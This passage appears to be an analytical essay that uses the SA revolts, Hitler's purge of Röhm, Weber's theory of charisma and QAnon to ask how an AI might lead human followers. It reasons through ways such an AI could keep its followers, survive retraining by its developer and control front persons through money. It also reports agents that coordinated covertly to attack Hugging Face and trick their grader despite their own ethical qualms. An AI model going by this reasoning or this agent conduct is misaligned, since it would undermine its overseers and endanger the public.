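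On the night of 30 August 1930, Stennes sent men from three units, including Sturm 33, to occupy the Berlin office. They carried a written order from him. Five guards from the SS, then a small force under the SA's overall command, refused to let them in. The stormtroopers broke down the door and beat the guards with chair legs, and the police of the republic that both groups hated had to restore order.

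Joseph Goebbels, who led the party in Berlin, asked Hitler to come. Hitler first went to several SA taverns, where some conversations grew heated, and met Stennes and the other commanders the next morning. That evening he spoke to about 2,000 stormtroopers, who welcomed him enthusiastically. He announced that he was taking over supreme command of the SA and gave it most of the credit for the party's success. He also raised money for it by adding a surcharge to party dues and increasing the joining fee. Stennes said he was satisfied.

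The settlement lasted seven months. At a rally on 10 September, the stormtroopers cheered Hitler but refused to greet Goebbels, and the Berlin party tried to win them over with free sandwiches. The SA remained short of money, apparently because the regional party offices couldn't distribute the new income properly. Röhm, the new chief of staff, then took several districts away from Stennes.

On 31 March 1931, Stennes's officers agreed not to accept his dismissal. Hitler dismissed him by telegram the next day. Stennes again occupied the party office, and also the offices of its newspaper. All five commanders of the Berlin regiments sided with him, as did two of the three in the surrounding region of Brandenburg. In some Berlin regiments, up to 30 per cent of the men reportedly followed him.

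Hitler made no concessions this time. The party sent in new commanders, including Edmund Heines from Silesia, and Hermann Göring took charge of expulsions with help from the head of the Berlin SS. Every SA leader in the region, down to the Sturmführer, had to declare their support for Hitler in writing by 12 April. The party also dissolved some units and the entire Berlin SA reserve. Many of the replacement leaders struggled with the work, but by July the SA had recovered.

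Stennes founded a rival organisation with its own stormtroopers. A landlord soon made it leave its first premises, and its alliance with another group of former Nazis broke up in September. By December it was running out of money and members. Most of his followers went back to the Nazis. Schuster concludes that loyalty to Hitler mattered far more to the men than the loyalty they had at first shown to Stennes or their regimental commanders.

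That is plausible, but going back was also in the men's interest. The Nazi SA could still offer hostels and kitchens, and it belonged to a party that was gaining votes, while Stennes could offer neither. The episode therefore can't show how many men would have followed Hitler without the food and shelter.

The rebels didn't think of themselves as disloyal. In an order dated 4 April, they argued that standing with their old leaders would show Hitler how much power he had in the SA. They claimed to know what he needed better than the people around him did. Hitler could contradict them in person, as he had done in the taverns the previous summer.

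### June 1934

Once Hitler was chancellor, Röhm wanted the SA to become the core of a new national army. The generals would not accept this, and Hitler needed their support to rearm and to succeed the dying president, Paul von Hindenburg. Göring and the SS leaders Heinrich Himmler and Reinhard Heydrich spread false evidence that Röhm was planning a coup.

On 30 June 1934, Hitler went to the Bavarian spa town where Röhm was staying and had him and other SA leaders arrested. Over the next two days, SS squads shot prisoners in Munich, Berlin and elsewhere, using weapons and transport supplied by the army. Röhm refused to kill himself, so two SS officers shot him in his cell. The dead included Heines, who had helped restore order after the Stennes revolt, and people outside the SA such as General von Schleicher and Gustav von Kahr. Historians have identified about 90 victims, but there may have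 been more. The cabinet then passed a law declaring the killings legal.

Despite its size, the SA put up almost no resistance. It had no warning, its most capable leaders were dead or in custody, and many of its men were about to go on leave. Loyalty to Hitler probably contributed too. Karl Ernst, the SA's commander in Berlin, reportedly died believing he was the victim of a plot against Hitler.

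Hitler could do this only because other armed men would obey him. In 1930, when the SS guard had five men, he settled the Berlin SA's revolt with a speech and a surcharge on party dues to fund the SA.

### Weber on charisma

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber had already described charismatic authority, which depends on belief in one person. He distinguished it from traditional authority, which people accept out of custom, and from legal authority, which comes from rules and belongs to an office. A charismatic leader has authority because his followers believe he has extraordinary gifts. He has no custom or office to fall back on, so he must keep proving himself, as a prophet does by working miracles or a warlord by winning battles. If he fails for long and his followers no longer benefit from his leadership, they will probably abandon him.

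Charisma also makes succession difficult. The leader's gifts belong to him, so when he dies the movement has to find someone with similar gifts or turn his authority into an office. Weber calls this change routinisation. Mussolini's new party, with its appointed officials, was partly an attempt to routinise his authority during his lifetime.

Weber's theory fits these episodes fairly well. The ras saw the truce of 1921 as a loss of nerve and immediately looked for another leader. Hitler was luckier, because two weeks after the first Stennes revolt the Nazis went from 12 seats in parliament to 107. But the theory is easy to apply in hindsight, because one can infer whether a leader proved himself from whether he kept his followers. Avoiding this circularity requires a measure of a leader's effect on people that doesn't depend on the outcome.

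### What Hitler's speeches did

*Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) tests whether the Nazi vote rose more in the places Hitler visited. It identifies 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million.

Hitler chose where to speak, favouring populous areas and, from 1932, places near an airfield, so simply comparing visited places with unvisited ones would mislead. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely each of about 1,000 counties and cities was to get a visit, given its size, earlier vote, party membership and other characteristics, including whether Goebbels had also spoken there. They paired each visited place with an unvisited one that had been about as likely to get a visit, and compared how the vote changed in each. They counted a place as visited if its centre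 was within ten kilometres of a speech, and excluded other places nearby because people there might also have heard Hitler.

Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of the eligible electorate in either direction, and hardly any were statistically significant. The exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932, which Hitler lost to Hindenburg. Hindenburg had restricted the campaign to six days and didn't campaign himself, while Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. These gained Hitler one or two percentage points where he spoke, according to IFLScience's *Hitler’s Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren’t the Deciding Factor in Nazi Party Rise*.

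Selb and Munzert had no record of who attended, so they can't say how a speech affected the people who heard it. They also measured only what Hitler's appearances added to a campaign that was going on everywhere. If his fame won votes equally in visited and unvisited towns, their method would miss it. But the study makes it hard to believe that he won over the country by speaking in one town after another.

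Election results can't show whether Hitler's followers would obey him, though. The 2,000 men who cheered him in September 1930 had already joined the SA, and he had to persuade them to accept his decisions. Selb and Munzert's data on party membership are slightly more relevant. Local party organisations did not grow systematically faster in the years after Hitler visited, but the membership samples were too small to show whether people joined in the following weeks. Even if they did, that would be little evidence of which orders they would carry out.

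Before 1927, many German states banned Hitler from speaking in public. Selb and Munzert cite police reports that attendance at Nazi meetings fell markedly during the ban in Bavaria. The economy was also recovering, so the ban may not have caused all of the decline. The party still survived two years in which its leader could hardly speak in public.

### The leaders in between

Most stormtroopers rarely saw Hitler but saw their Sturmführer almost every day. The Sturmführer brought them their orders, interpreted them, and knew who had stayed at home. The men who broke into the Berlin party office in 1930 had an order from Stennes, whom they may never have spoken to, but a regimental commander led them there. The Italian squads depended even more on their local leaders because they had almost no national command until late 1921.

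A leader at the top needs middle leaders, but any of them could take a unit away from him. In April 1931, seven of the eight SA regimental commanders in Berlin and Brandenburg tried to. If the reported figures are right, at least 70 per cent of the men in each Berlin regiment stayed in the movement, and most of the others soon came back. A middle leader could evidently get his men to storm an office more easily than he could get them to leave the movement. Hitler's name, the party's money and the men's friends in other units all helped to keep them in it.

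Purging middle leaders also forced the party to put less experienced men in charge of units they didn't know. Hitler could accept that because the SA had plenty of candidates and some time to recover, which a small new force might not have.

### An AI in the leader's place

An AI would have advantages over Hitler as a leader. Nobody could imprison or shoot it. Hitler had time to visit only a few taverns, but an AI could talk to every follower every evening. It could answer complaints about money on the day they arose, before they led to violence. Because it could reach the men directly, it would depend less on what their local leaders chose to pass on.

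An AI leader's disadvantages begin when its followers have to take risks. In Munich in 1923, Hitler marched near the front of the column, and the police killed the man beside him. His followers could remember that when he later asked them to face danger. An AI could not share physical danger with its followers. It could say that it risked being switched off for their sake, and users already attached to a chatbot might find that moving.

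An AI also can't punish anyone in person. It could cut off a follower's pay or turn his friends against him, but to stop a unit that had begun attacking the wrong people, it would need other followers willing to use force, as Hitler had in the SS. It would have to build a second force to control the first, and then find a way to control the second.

An AI would prove its success in different ways, perhaps by making good predictions, paying promptly or winning a lawsuit for someone. Nothing in Weber's theory rules out followers seeing these as evidence of extraordinary gifts. Broken promises would likewise count against it.

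The authorities could act against an AI in ways they never could against Hitler. Besides cutting off its computing power, they could block its accounts, much as the Bavarian government stopped Hitler from speaking. They could also alter it. A developer that still controlled the model could retrain it or rewrite its instructions so that it told its followers to go home. President Svinhufvud's radio address persuaded the rebels in Finland, who respected him, to do the same. Such a message would damage the AI's control whether or not its followers believed it. They might respect it even more than the Finnish rebels respected Svinhufvud's address, because it would come from their own leader, or they might conclude that the authorities had captured the real AI and stop trusting anything it sent them.

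### How far copies stay united

Hitler's commanders disagreed about what he wanted, but he was one person and could settle the matter himself. To talk to thousands of followers at once, an AI would run many copies of itself, and these might disagree with each other.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents provides some evidence on this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI could redact the report, but they write that, except where noted, no redaction hid anything important to their conclusions.

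OpenAI was testing the agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them apart. Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and about 1,200 came to use it this way. Their goal was to trick the program they thought would check their work. Some broke into Hugging Face, largely to try to learn how that program worked, and about 700 joined the attack.

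Many of the other 500 agents probably didn't refuse, but had stopped running before the attack or were never on the board at the right time. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. In their written reasoning, agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them. The forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, describes one agent that decided the activity was malicious and stayed out. A commentary in Social Europe argues that such refusals are random rather than principled, since the same models refused in some runs and joined in others. Random refusals might be harder for an AI trying to command a force to deal with, because it couldn't tell in advance which copy would refuse.

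Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the checking program or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| To see what they might find | 44 |
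| Another agent assigned the work, or agents divided it up | 25 |
| To reset the software they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, only a quarter of the agents joined even partly because of an assignment or a division of labour, while nearly all expected to learn something useful for their own tasks. The agents acted together mainly because the same trick would have helped all of them.

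But some agents did follow others' lead. One became a major coordinator and sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. It had taken over from an earlier agent on the same task, which passed on its notes in compressed files. Weber's problem of succession hardly arose, because the new coordinator could continue where the old one had stopped. A few agents ruined their own chances of passing the test to get information for the group, sometimes after others had pressed them to keep a promise. But most of the examples involve agents that thought they had little chance of passing anyway.

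The agents also interfered with each other's work. They developed rules for putting work on hold and vetoing plans, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead. Another found that somebody had changed its files despite a hold. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action. Agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, which let a reader check that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages, but one agent acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature.

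A human follower would probably check even less often. Signatures would protect an AI's followers from an outsider posing as their leader, but not from anyone who had taken over the machine that held the key.

This is limited evidence about whether an AI's copies would stay united. The agents were not copies of a single model, had no human followers, and had been running for a few days at most. They may also have been trained to work together. If each copy looked after a group of people and judged its success by what happened to that group, the copies might develop different goals, as the ras did. Even the agents at OpenAI, which were working on the same problem, overwrote each other's files.

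### Q and his interpreters

In October 2017, somebody using the name Q began posting on an anonymous message board, claiming to be a US government insider. Over three years, Q posted nearly 5,000 messages, many of them short and cryptic, about a secret war between Donald Trump and a ring of child abusers in the American elite. Nobody verified who Q was. In 2022, *The New York Times* reported that two teams of language analysts had identified the likely writers as Paul Furber, an early promoter of the posts, and Ron Watkins, who had helped run a site that hosted them. Both men denied it.

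One of Q's first posts predicted that Hillary Clinton would be arrested within days. She wasn't, but the QAnon movement grew anyway. Followers explained failed predictions as deliberate misdirection or as mistakes in their own reading. Weber would have expected such failures to cost a leader his authority. Q may have avoided this because followers did so much of the interpreting that they could blame themselves when a prophecy failed. They also had a real leader in Trump, who held office, so their loyalty didn't depend entirely on Q.

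Most QAnon followers read, argued and made videos, but a few committed crimes. In June 2018 an armed man blocked a bridge near the Hoover Dam with a home-made armoured vehicle and demanded the release of a government report that QAnon followers had been waiting for. Other followers took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, but Trump had called that crowd to Washington, and Q had posted nothing since 8 December 2020. Q had mostly told followers to trust a plan and wait, so QAnon's history doesn't show whether they would have obeyed an order to fight.

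Q also couldn't control what followers believed. Some became convinced that John F. Kennedy Jr., who died in a plane crash in 1999, was alive and would return. When asked in 2018 whether Kennedy was alive, Q said no. The belief survived, and in November 2021 several hundred people gathered in Dallas to wait for him. Some stayed for months around Michael Protzman, who had become popular by decoding hidden messages and whom, unlike Q, they could meet in person.

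After Q stopped posting and Joe Biden took office, some followers gave up, while others set new dates for Trump's return. The American pollster Public Religion Research Institute classed 14 per cent of Americans as QAnon believers in 2021 and 23 per cent in 2023. It counted people who agreed with a few broad statements, many of whom had probably never read a post by Q. The ideas could spread without the leader, but nobody was directing the people who held them. When new posts appeared under Q's name in June 2022, many followers doubted they were genuine, partly because the administrators of the site that hosted them could have written them.

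An AI could avoid some of this by answering every follower's questions, which Q rarely did, though the Kennedy story suggests that an answer doesn't always settle the matter. If the AI went silent, its most likely replacements would be followers like Protzman, whom the others could meet in person.

### A human in front

An AI might avoid these problems by working through a front person, who could stand on a platform, visit a tavern and go to prison if necessary. Followers could see him and shout his name, and elites and police could deal with him as they would with any other politician.

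The front person might not know what he was part of. An ambitious local politician could use an AI for his speeches and strategy, find that its advice worked, and rely on it more and more while believing that every decision was his own. This would be hard to detect, since many politicians will presumably use AI in similar ways. But the AI could only advise him. If he got frightened or fell out with an ally, he could ignore it, and it couldn't insist without revealing that it had aims of its own.

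A figurehead who knew that an AI ran the movement could take direct orders from it, but he could also sell his story or go to the police. He could bargain with the AI too, because he would be hard to replace once the followers knew his face and were loyal to him. Every success the AI arranged would count, in Weber's terms, as proof of his gifts, so he would need the AI less as the movement grew.

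The AI would have some hold over a front person if it controlled the money. Stennes took seven regimental commanders with him and still had almost nothing left by the end of the year. A front person who broke with the AI might likewise be unable to pay for the hostels, but he could look for another sponsor and get advice on strategy from a rival company's model.

Using several front persons would make the AI less dependent on any one of them. It would also put the AI in Mussolini's position in 1921, with local leaders who each commanded their own men and could compare what they knew about their shared leader.

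Hitler began as an agent of Captain Karl Mayr, who ran a propaganda unit for the army in Munich. In 1919 Mayr picked him out as a promising speaker, had him trained and sent him to observe a small party that later became the Nazi Party. Within two years Hitler was its leader and no longer needed Mayr. Mayr turned against the Nazis, joined the Reichsbanner and died in the Buchenwald concentration camp in 1945.
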